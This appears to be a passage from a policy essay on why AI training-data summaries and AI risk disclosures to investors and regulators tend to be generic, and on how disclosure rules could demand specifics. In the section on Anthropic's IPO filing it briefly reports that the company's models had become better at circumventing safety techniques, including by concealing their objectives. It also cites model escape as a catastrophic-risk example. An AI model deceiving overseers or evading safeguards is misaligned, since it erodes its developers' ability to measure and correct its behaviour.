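- Websites. The developer must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content it scraped. If it scraped a million domains, the list would have 100,000 names. Smaller firms list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
- AI models that produced synthetic training data, if they are on the market.

The form asks for much less about other data, to protect trade secrets. For licensed data, developers state only whether they have such agreements and what type of content they cover. They have to name private datasets from other sources only if the public already knows about them. They report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes. The middle box covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. Most of the largest models probably belong in the top box, so the Commission has deliberately made this answer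 generic.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how the same company responded to the more detailed questions:

| Topic | OpenAI's answer | Would it be true of a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with no version given | Often, because many developers use it |
| Crawler | GPTBot | No |
| Period of crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 | Probably not |
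| Most important websites | Categories such as "legal and government resources" | Yes |
| Licensed data | "Other" | Yes |
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | Yes, for most of the largest models |
| Models that made synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed models | No |

OpenAI's EU document contains several specific answers that its California text lacks, which suggests that a rule with precise questions can produce more informative text. But the EU document covers one model instead of all OpenAI's systems, and the EU threatens larger penalties. Either difference could also have contributed.

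OpenAI also avoided answering some of the questions directly. The form provides only "yes" and "no" boxes for whether a developer has commercial licences for its data. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and wrote that it enters into broad partnerships that "may include" access to private content. For the latest date of data collection, OpenAI wrote that it had collected "some data" no later than 6 August 2026, which would be true of any model with some training data collected by that date.

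Specific answers make inconsistencies easier to notice. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but gave the EU a crawling period that starts in 2013, more than two years before the company existed. There may be a good explanation, since the EU form also covers crawling on a developer's behalf. If OpenAI had written "various periods" in both documents, readers could not have noticed the discrepancy.

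The Commission's own wording may have encouraged vague answers about websites. The form's instructions call for a list of domain names such as "example.com" and suggest a downloadable file, but the accompanying notice twice refers to a "summarised narrative form". Bertuzzi (2025) reported that it was also unclear whether the 10% applied to each type of content separately or to all types combined, and that the vagueness could encourage firms to disclose less. OpenAI's categories fit the notice's looser wording but do not follow the form's instructions.

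### Missing summaries and vague ones

A large developer that fails to publish the required training-data summary faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the EU's AI-labelling rules. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce this requirement. Models on the market before August 2025 do not need a summary until August 2027.

Before enforcement began, most large developers had published no training-data summary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), published in March, found only a handful of summaries, three of them from small organisations that emphasised data transparency. An article in Tech Policy Press reported none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the AI Office could begin enforcement.

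At least 39 summaries had been published by 7 August, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a survey by the Irish research group AIAL. AIAL estimated that another 20, about a third of the total, were missing. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, although AIAL accepts that one summary might legally cover both. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which AIAL found a summary.

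The summaries that did exist were often vague. AIAL graded 38 of them, mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No developer listed the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl without giving the version, so readers could not look up which pages it contained. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, without saying whether it did.

Google published a single document for a broad family of models, even though AIAL believed the models differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral, a French developer, published separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often revealed important differences. So developers can be more specific about individual models, at least on some topics.

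The threat of fines seems to have done more to reduce the number of missing summaries than to improve their content. This would make sense if developers think they can be punished for publishing nothing but probably not for being vague. However, AIAL's grades are preliminary and reflect its own reading of the law. The AI Office may take a different view and can order developers to correct their summaries. OpenAI's September summary for GPT-6 Astra still contained no list of websites.

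A broader measure also shows how little developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The researchers designed a set of indicators, had outsiders review them, and invited 23 companies to submit reports. Seven did, and the researchers wrote reports for another six. They then scored the reports and let the companies respond before finalizing the results.

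The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and without IBM the average would have been about 36. According to The AI Downside, ten developers averaged 37 in 2023, when none received a point for disclosing the copyright or licence status of its data. The small difference between the averages is weak evidence of progress, because the researchers had changed the indicators and the number of companies.

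The index mainly shows which facts are missing. A company with a low score may not have written generic text, since it could publish a few precise facts and leave out everything else. The scores show that some companies can disclose far more than others. Writer and AI21 Labs, which like IBM sell mainly to businesses, also scored well above average. They may have more to gain from openness than developers of popular chatbots, whose customers rarely ask about training data.

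### Documents for specialists

Developers could reply that they do not write these documents for ordinary customers. The Commission had in mind the general public, but also copyright holders, researchers, privacy advocates and firms that build products on a model. A few specialists may be able to use details that almost everyone else ignores.

Most people have no use for the name of a crawler such as GPTBot, but website owners can use it to add an instruction telling the crawler to stay away. AIAL found that Mistral had not named its crawler, so website owners could not block it this way.

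A specific statement also gives specialists something to check, which is useful even when the information it points to is missing. Anthropic told Californians that each model's card gives the period of data collection. Johnston looked for it in the card for Claude Opus 4.7 and did not find it.

The defence that experts will read what customers don't works only for specific text. An expert can find a fact buried in a 200-page system card, but expertise does not help with a sentence that would be true of every model. Experts also can't always investigate for themselves. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets.

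A novelist usually wants to know whether a developer used their book, and even a specific summary, such as a list of websites, may not show this. Shen and colleagues describe a service that would tell people whether a particular text was used, but neither California nor the EU requires one. The Commission only recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped content from a particular site. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) found that none of the copyright rules and proposals it examined required developers to measure how much a work had influenced a model's output.

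*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that even disclosing a dataset's contents is not enough for accountability if the public cannot see the practices, standards and reasoning behind it. For example, a list might show that a developer used a medical website, but not why the developer thought the site was reliable.

### Why developers prefer to be general

Developers' best argument against disclosure is that their choice of data is a trade secret. When xAI sued California in December 2025, it argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). PPC Land reports that xAI claims in its complaint that if OpenAI learned of an important dataset xAI was using, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire the same data.

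This is a plausible reason not to publish an unusual source or the exact mixture of data, but a poor reason to write that the data "may" include copyrighted works or personal information, because a rival would learn nothing useful from a plain "yes". It also cannot explain why OpenAI's California text omits Common Crawl and GPTBot, which the company has named in its EU summary.

Security could also justify some secrecy, because someone who knew exactly which obscure websites a developer relied on could plant misleading or malicious text there. This is a reason to withhold particular sources, but it doesn't justify being vague about whether the data contains personal information.

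Fear of lawsuits probably matters as well. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that naming sources could expose developers to legal claims. Johnston mentions a $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic faced over its training data. Suppose naming a dataset adds a 1% chance of a $500 million claim, and a vague answer carries a 10% chance of a $2 million penalty. The expected cost is then $5 million for naming the dataset and $200,000 for staying vague.

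A regulator should give this argument less weight, at least in Europe. The Law Society notes that copyright holders have to prove that a developer used their work. The EU requires training-data summaries partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so a developer that stays vague to avoid their claims defeats that purpose.

Developers have a stronger case against demands for a complete list of copyrighted works. Another California bill, AB 412, would require them to identify the registered works they used. In an article republished by Techdirt, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called this practically impossible because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of such works. OpenAI has also opposed having to tell copyright holders whether their works are in its training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers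 To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

xAI's lawsuit could decide how much detail California may demand. The company argues that AB 2013 violates its freedom of speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual descriptions of a product and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block California's training-data disclosure law while xAI's challenge to it continues, partly because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (order quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but saw "a distinct possibility" that it would (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026).

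xAI also argues that the law is too vague to be constitutional. Industry objections had helped to make it vague in the first place, by turning a description of each dataset into a "high-level summary". At a hearing before the federal appeals court on 18 November, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts fear a ruling for xAI could undermine other transparency laws. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remained in force.

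## AI risk disclosures to investors and regulators

Companies also write about AI in documents where a wrong statement can lead to a lawsuit. Publicly traded American companies must tell investors what could harm their business, and most large ones now mention AI. New laws require the biggest AI developers to report the dangers their models pose to the public.

### Why companies list every risk they can think of

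A risk factor is a passage in a company's filings that warns investors about something that could hurt the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has formally required risk factors in share offerings since 1982. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the SEC extended the requirement in 2005 to quarterly reports and to annual reports on Form 10-K. The current rule calls for the "material factors" that make an investment speculative or risky, and discourages listing risks that could apply to any company.

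The law protects companies that list many risks. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a company is generally safe from lawsuits over a mistaken forecast if it published the forecast with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. Suppose a software company forecasts 20% growth, and a rival's AI product then takes half its customers. The company could probably rely on this safe harbour if it had warned about competition from AI. Its shareholders would have a better case if it had listed 40 other dangers but omitted that one.

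Drafting an extra risk factor takes a lawyer a few hours, and shareholders have little reason to sue over a warning they didn't need. Courts have held that boilerplate does not count as meaningful caution. But a company cannot know in advance which warnings a judge will consider specific enough, so it has reason to include more of them.

The 1995 act does not protect forecasts made in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. This makes companies more cautious, because investors in an IPO can sue over an important omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

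Companies also have reason to copy each other's warnings. Reusing a warning that ten competitors already print takes little effort, and a company that leaves it out may later have to explain to a court why it alone failed to see the danger.

### The rise of AI risk factors

Among the large American companies in the S&P 500, the share reporting AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in filings available by mid-August 2025, according to The Conference Board (2025), a business research group. A later count in the group's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* put the share at 83% as of December 2025. Fortune (2025) notes that the group defines AI broadly enough to include robotics and automation, so some of these companies may be describing technology they have used for years.

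Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual filings from over 7,000 American companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, though smaller companies mention AI less often.

About 26% of all the companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in their business descriptions. These warnings are not necessarily excessive, because a property company that doesn't use AI can still lose money to criminals who use it to write convincing emails.

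### How specific the warnings are

The best measurement of generic text comes from Britain, where companies must also describe their main risks each year. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to read 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies and grade what they wrote about AI:

- Boilerplate could appear unchanged in almost any report. Their example is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business".
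- Moderate text names an area of risk but gives no mechanism or remedy, as in "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations".
- Substantive text explains how the harm could happen and what the company is doing about it. For example, a company might state how much it has spent to bring three particular systems into line with the EU's AI Act.

In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8% in 2020. Of those reports, about 11% were graded boilerplate, 79% moderate and 10% substantive, so only 4.3% of all reports received the substantive grade. The substantive share of reports mentioning AI risk has stayed near 10% since 2023, so companies have written much more about AI risk without becoming noticeably more specific.

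Jaworski and Sutton conclude that pure boilerplate is rare. However, their example of a moderate passage would also be true of most companies that use AI, so it is generic by the test of whether a rival could use the same sentence. If most moderate passages are like it, generic text could make up far more than 11% of the total.

The 4.3% figure may also be too low. Each report received the grade given to most of its passages, so a report with one substantive passage and three moderate ones counted as moderate. The line between the two grades is subjective, and Jaworski and Sutton describe their scores as approximate.

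Companies almost never report harm that AI has already caused. In six years and part of a seventh, only four British reports described an incident caused by AI. Some companies may have had no serious incidents, and others may have reported theirs elsewhere.

The American evidence on wording is less systematic. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies and found broad boilerplate in every group they examined, but did not count how often it occurred. Meta, for example, told investors there was "no assurance" that AI would improve its products. The large technology companies tended to blame risks on misuse by others rather than on faults in their own systems. Cognizant, an IT services company, warned more concretely that the cost of testing AI for security, accuracy and bias could reduce its profit margins.

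Jaworski and Sutton offer several explanations for vague disclosures. Annual reports may encourage cautious language, or boards may not yet understand their AI risks well enough to describe them. Companies may want to show regulators that they are aware of AI, or they may fear that details would lead to lawsuits and alarm investors.

### What investors can learn from a risk factor

Even a generic warning can be informative when few companies give it. Suppose 100 of 500 large companies face a serious threat from AI. In the first year, 40 of those 100 mention AI as a risk, as do 20 of the other 400. Companies that face the threat are therefore 8 times as likely to give the warning as those that don't (a likelihood ratio of 8), and 40 of the 60 companies that give it, or 67%, face a serious threat.

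Two years later, 415 companies mention AI, including 98 of the 100 under threat and 317 of the others. The likelihood ratio has fallen to 1.2, and the chance that a company mentioning AI is under threat has fallen to 24%, barely above the 20% an investor would have guessed without the disclosure. This could happen even if the warning's wording stayed the same. The totals of 60 and 415 match the Conference Board's 12% and 83%, but the split between threatened and other companies is invented.

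Accounting research supports the idea that new warnings are informative. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared each company's filings with its earlier ones. Companies that changed their wording later had lower share returns than those that repeated it, and changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Investors mostly failed to react to this information when the filings came out.

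Specific text also seems to affect prices. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how often companies' risk factors included details such as names, places, dates and amounts of money. The stock market reacted more strongly to filings with more of these details, and analysts were better at judging the companies' risks. This is a correlation, and companies with something important to report may write in more detail. Neither study is about AI.

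Campbell, Chen and colleagues found in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014) that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them in their risk factors, and that investors took this into account. An investor may therefore learn something from the length of an AI risk factor even when its sentences are generic, though this becomes harder once companies lengthen their warnings to match their competitors'.

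### The SEC's attempts to shorten the list

In 2020 the SEC changed the rule to discourage generic text. If a company's risk factors run to more than 15 pages, it must add a summary of no more than two pages. Companies must group their risks under headings and put any that could apply to every company at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". The SEC also replaced "most significant" risks with "material" risks, to focus companies on what matters to investors.

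Neither requirement penalizes generic warnings. A company can keep all its general risks if it moves them to the end. It can also avoid the general heading by adding a detail about itself, such as changing "cyberattacks could harm any business" to "cyberattacks could harm our 12 warehouses". The summary may help readers, but many companies don't have to write one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a 2024 report that put the average length of risk disclosures in recent Fortune 500 filings at 13 pages, just below the length at which a summary is required.

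Companies wrote more about cyberattacks after the SEC issued its earlier guidance on cybersecurity, but according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, researchers still disagree about whether these disclosures improved. In 2023 the SEC adopted a stricter rule that requires companies to disclose how they manage cybersecurity risks and who is responsible for them.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, was a commissioner when the agency extended risk factors to annual reports in 2005. He recalls that regulators expected "two or three pages" of them, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*. Atkins now calls risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". In a February 2026 speech quoted in Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026), he argued that companies could concentrate on their distinctive risks if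 they did not have to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency" to protect themselves from lawsuits.

JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) describes two possible solutions that Atkins and another SEC official suggested. The first is a standard list of baseline risks. If the list included "new technology may disrupt our business", a company would not need to repeat it, and anything it wrote about AI would more likely be about its own situation.

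The other idea is a safe harbour from liability. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, wants one for events that would affect most companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. Companies would then have much less reason to list such events. But Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, replied that when many companies share a risk, investors most need to know how each one is exposed and what it plans to do.

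AI is a good example of the Norwegian fund's concern. It affects most companies, but a translation agency could lose its entire business to AI, while a gravel quarry might see little effect. If the SEC treated AI as a general risk and excused companies from discussing it, even the translation agency could leave that risk out of its disclosures.

The SEC has not yet turned these ideas into a rule. In November 2026 it proposed changes to another part of the same regulation, but they concern executive pay (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms*, 2026).

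### Anthropic's 93 pages of risks

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before an IPO. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in the filing by Anthropic's rival SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts their length at 69,800 words; Meta's IPO filing had 15,600. At 250 words a minute, Anthropic's risk factors would take more than four and a half hours to read.

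A long list can still contain specific warnings. The table groups eight of the risks described in news reports according to whether a competitor could truthfully print the same warning.

| Anthropic's warning | Would it be true of a rival? |
|---|---|
| Its dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation and put off customers | No |
| It depends on a few customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, for much of its revenue | No |
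| Its best models could give meaningful help to someone developing chemical or biological weapons | Only of the most advanced developers |
| Its models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misbehaving model could undermine both | Only of the most advanced developers |
| The insurance industry may be unable to cover an AI catastrophe | Yes, of any advanced developer |
| An accident with another company's AI could damage the whole industry | Yes, of any AI developer |
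| It may not obtain enough computing power | Yes, of most AI developers |
| It may lose important staff | Yes, of almost any company |

The Pentagon warning is the easiest to check. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the US Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow all lawful uses of its models. The two companies in the customer warning are also easy to identify. An investor choosing between AI developers could use either warning.

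The warnings about weapons and internal research do little to separate Anthropic from its closest competitors, but they are useful because they describe how harm could come about. Nolan reports that Anthropic also told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic added that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline as a result", which is much more informative than a warning that AI is risky.

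The most widely reported passage is vaguer. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Almost any leading developer could write the same, since Anthropic is reporting other people's concerns and does not say how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger. Mowshowitz also calls such filings mostly "repetitious boilerplate", though with parts that matter.

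The passage can still help an investor compare AI with another industry, just as the warning on a cigarette pack can help someone choose between categories of product.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. This is largely because the disclosure rule covers what could make the shares a bad investment. A developer has to mention a danger to the public only if it could also hurt shareholders, for example through lawsuits or new regulation.

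### What frontier developers must tell regulators

Laws in California, New York and the European Union explicitly require disclosures about risks to public safety. They apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and its results.

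New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), it requires a published framework and a report on each model, and a system card may be enough for the report. Developers must review the framework every year and explain any important change within 30 days.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can follow the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The chapter requires them to examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

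| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Framework and a report on each model | Framework and a report on each model | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What only the regulator sees | Summaries of risks from the developer's own use of its models, normally every three months | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months | Full framework and model reports |
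| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Several developers had published frameworks before any of these laws applied, and some of these frameworks distinguish between models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day in May 2025 but applied its stricter safeguards only to Opus 4. Readers could infer that Anthropic saw more potential risk in Opus 4, which they could not have learned from the same warning on both models.

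### Could a developer give every model the same answer?

A developer might try to comply by announcing that all its models may pose a catastrophic risk. That statement would be hard to prove false, but it would not satisfy SB 53 alone, because the law requires a summary of the risk assessment and its results. The EU's AI Office could also reject a report that did not examine the four named dangers.

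Over-warning is also expensive here, because a rating can oblige the developer to act. Suppose a company releases five models a year, and its framework requires $20 million of extra safeguards for any model it rates as dangerous. Only one of the five is dangerous, and testing costs $2 million per model. Testing all five and adding safeguards to the dangerous one would cost $30 million, while rating all five as dangerous without testing would cost $100 million.

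The cheapest choice would be to declare all five safe without testing. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a developer that had run no tests would struggle to use that defense. Still, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the $30 million cost of testing and safeguards. The risk of a lawsuit or a ruined reputation after an accident probably discourages false reassurance more than the fine does.

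A developer may also give every model a high rating out of honest uncertainty. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the stricter safeguards, but it could not rule this out. In July 2025 OpenAI likewise treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. These decisions were reasonable, but as models improve, every new flagship may receive the same rating, which would then no longer distinguish between them.

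The EU's chapter partly addresses this. For each danger, developers must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A developer whose models have all passed the first level must therefore describe the next one.

SB 53 has a weaker defence against generic frameworks. Each developer writes its own, and the state can fine it for breaking its promises, so developers have a reason to keep those promises vague. A developer could break a promise to delay any model that scores above 50% on a particular weapons test, but a promise of "appropriate safeguards" commits it to almost nothing, and its rivals could copy the wording.

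### When a company's statements disagree

A company that describes the same risk to investors, regulators and customers has to keep its descriptions consistent. Pao and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Cooley, warn that courts can compare every report required by the new AI laws with a company's other statements. They cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from 7 in 2023.

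The main example is Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suggested publicly that the car had stopped on impact, but federal and state rules required it to tell regulators what had happened. Shareholders sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge compared the public statements with the regulatory record and allowed important parts of the case to continue. The ruling did not decide whether Cruise had broken the law, but it showed how a report to a regulator can help investors sue.

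A risk factor can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 an American appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over filings that treated privacy failures as a future risk after Google had discovered one. This may explain why Anthropic told investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The threat of a lawsuit can thus lead to more informative disclosures, since a company with no known failures could not truthfully write "have been".

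The same threat would make it risky for a developer to tell customers that its models are safe while telling California that they may cause a catastrophe. A recent Connecticut law also requires large frontier developers to give their directors and officers quarterly summaries of employees' internal reports about catastrophic risk. If an accident later caused the share price to fall, investors could use these summaries to argue that the company had known its public statements were false.

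A contradiction between two statements is easiest to prove when both are specific. Cruise had described its cars as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4" autonomy. The judge allowed shareholders to challenge only the second description, because an engineering standard defines Level 4. Pao and colleagues conclude that companies should prefer plain, nontechnical language in public, since courts are less likely to measure it against a standard. They also advise companies to check their statements for words such as "all" and "every".

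This is sensible advice for a client, but it encourages generic text. If a developer says only that it takes catastrophic risk seriously, a court may dismiss the statement as puffery, meaning praise too vague for anyone to rely on. Liability for contradictions can help keep specific statements honest, but developers will have little reason to make them unless a rule requires it.

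## How to write a rule that a blanket statement does not satisfy

Universal disclosure is attractive because the law punishes omissions more than unnecessary statements. Blanket statements also take little effort, regulators accept them, and readers cannot tell them from considered ones. Lawmakers can change each of these conditions, but some critics think doing so is wasted effort because disclosure rules fail however they are written.

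### Is disclosure worth repairing?

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), a summary of a book written with Schneider, Ben-Shahar concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that a disclosure rule succeeds only if lawmakers choose the right facts, firms collect and explain them, and readers understand them and use them in a decision, all of which are difficult. Disclosures also compete for readers' attention, and lawmakers consider one rule at a time, so nobody is responsible for the total.

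Ben-Shahar and Schneider also expect firms to disclose too much when a law is vague and they fear punishment. They describe how people can obey a rule's wording but not its purpose. For example, one unit of the University of Michigan hospital used a single consent statement for all its procedures and gave it to patients just before treatment.

In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Bubb (2015) accepts much of this but thinks lawmakers should judge each disclosure on the evidence instead of presuming against all of them. Bubb's best counterexample is salad dressing. Before nutrition labels became compulsory in the United States, makers of low-fat dressings usually printed the fat content and makers of high-fat dressings usually did not. Once every bottle had to carry a label, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly. Every product had a label, but the numbers on the labels differed, so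 shoppers could compare dressings.

*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes an "action cycle" in which buyers understand new information and change what they buy, and firms then notice the change and improve their products. A blanket statement stops the cycle at the start because it gives buyers no reason to choose differently. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) adds that information must reach people when and where they already make the choice. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window does this, but reports of hospital errors mostly don't, because patients rely on their doctors' advice and often have little choice of hospital.

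Even the hygiene grades' success is disputed. An influential 2003 study by Jin and Leslie found that the grades cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, improved the data and methods and found that the result did not hold up. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their finding but reported that the decline was not significant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California.

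The critics are therefore right that even a simple, popular label may not work. But much of their evidence comes from long documents such as mortgage papers and medical consent forms, so it is weaker evidence against a short label that varies from product to product. Their point that disclosures compete for readers' attention applies to any fix, because longer labels take up more of that attention and rarer labels take up less.

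### Asking for a fact

A rule can require a fact that differs between products. A blanket statement then takes more work, because the firm has to look up that fact. California did this when it required short Proposition 65 warnings to name a chemical, and the EU did the same when it asked AI developers to name their crawlers.

A disclosure rule should ask questions that developers cannot answer with "may". For example, a form could ask whether a model's training data includes copyrighted books and accept only "yes", "no" or "we have not checked". A developer that had never checked would have to say so. Under California's current law, developers can avoid choosing between these answers by writing "may include".

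A fact can also help people who make opposite mistakes. Bubb reanalysed a survey that asked smokers how many of every 100 smokers die of a smoking-related illness. The correct answer was about 50, and only 41.5% of the smokers guessed too low. A frightening picture tends to raise everyone's guess, so it would make the other 58.5% less accurate. Printing the correct number should help people who guessed too low or too high, if they read it.

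The main drawback of a precise rule is that lawmakers must know in advance which fact matters. The Clery Act, which requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish crime statistics, shows how such a rule can produce misleading figures. Ben-Shahar and Schneider report that colleges must count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident, so assaulting five students counts as five crimes, while robbing five students together counts as one. Colleges publish totals instead of rates, so a large college looks more dangerous than a small one. Encouraging students to report crimes also makes a college look worse.

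Firms can get round a requirement to state a specific fact by giving the most common true answer, such as naming lead on every warning. They can also reject the form's options and add their own, as OpenAI did with a box marked "Other". A specific fact is therefore most useful when customers, competitors or inspectors can check it.

### Thresholds, penalties and safe harbours

A penalty for false labels corrects the law's bias towards excessive labelling. But used alone, it can push firms to add the labelled property so that the label is true, as in the earlier example of the manufacturer facing an expected penalty of $3,000 for a false label.

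A threshold makes accurate labeling cheaper because the firm no longer has to prove that its product is completely free of the property. Suppose the threshold cuts the cost of the manufacturer's test from $3,000 to $600, and the chance that its product needs a label stays at 5%.

| Option | Neither remedy | Penalty only | Threshold only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
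| Test and label accurately | $3,025 | $3,025 | $625 | $625 |
| Label without testing | $500 | $3,350 | $500 | $3,350 |
| Add the property and label | $700 | $700 | $700 | $700 |
| Cheapest option | Label without testing | Add the property | Label without testing | Test |

The firm tests its product only when the law includes both the threshold and the penalty. It still over-warns if the law has only the threshold, and it adds the property if the law has only the penalty.

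Testing is the cheapest choice only by a thin margin. If the test misses the property one time in ten, the firm still has a 0.5% chance of paying $100,000 for an omission. This raises the expected cost of testing to about $1,120, which makes adding the property the cheapest choice again. A safe harbour for firms that make a documented inquiry can solve the problem. A firm that tested properly and kept the records would owe nothing for an honest mistake, so testing would again cost about $620.

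California's Proposition 65 safe harbour protects firms that use approved wording, so regulators accept a blanket statement from a firm that has investigated nothing. A safe harbour for inquiry would instead protect a firm that had investigated, even if it then left the label off. Covering missing labels is essential, because a firm could otherwise avoid liability for them by labelling everything.

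These remedies have drawbacks for the public and for firms. A threshold leaves some people without a warning, as the Dutch sesame rule does for the most sensitive allergy sufferers. A penalty for false labels may discourage a firm from warning about a hazard it suspects. Testing is harder on small producers, since a $600 testing cost is trivial for a product that sells a million units but could wipe out the profit on a few hundred loaves.

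A firm can sometimes get below a threshold without changing the product. Suppose a rule exempts anything with less than 0.5 grams of an ingredient per serving. A biscuit with 0.6 grams in a 30-gram serving becomes exempt if the manufacturer redefines a serving as 20 grams, which contains only 0.4 grams of the ingredient. Lawmakers can prevent this by fixing the serving size. A firm can also easily fake a documented inquiry if it can hire a consultant who never finds anything, so somebody has to check the inquiries.

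### Auditing the labels

A penalty for false labels deters firms only if someone checks for them. With the $3,000 test, the expected penalty has to exceed about $2,660 before testing is cheaper than a blanket label. If regulators check 2% of labels, the fine must be about $133,000. With the $600 test, a fine of about $6,600 is enough. Setting a threshold therefore lets regulators deter over-warning with much smaller fines or far fewer inspections.

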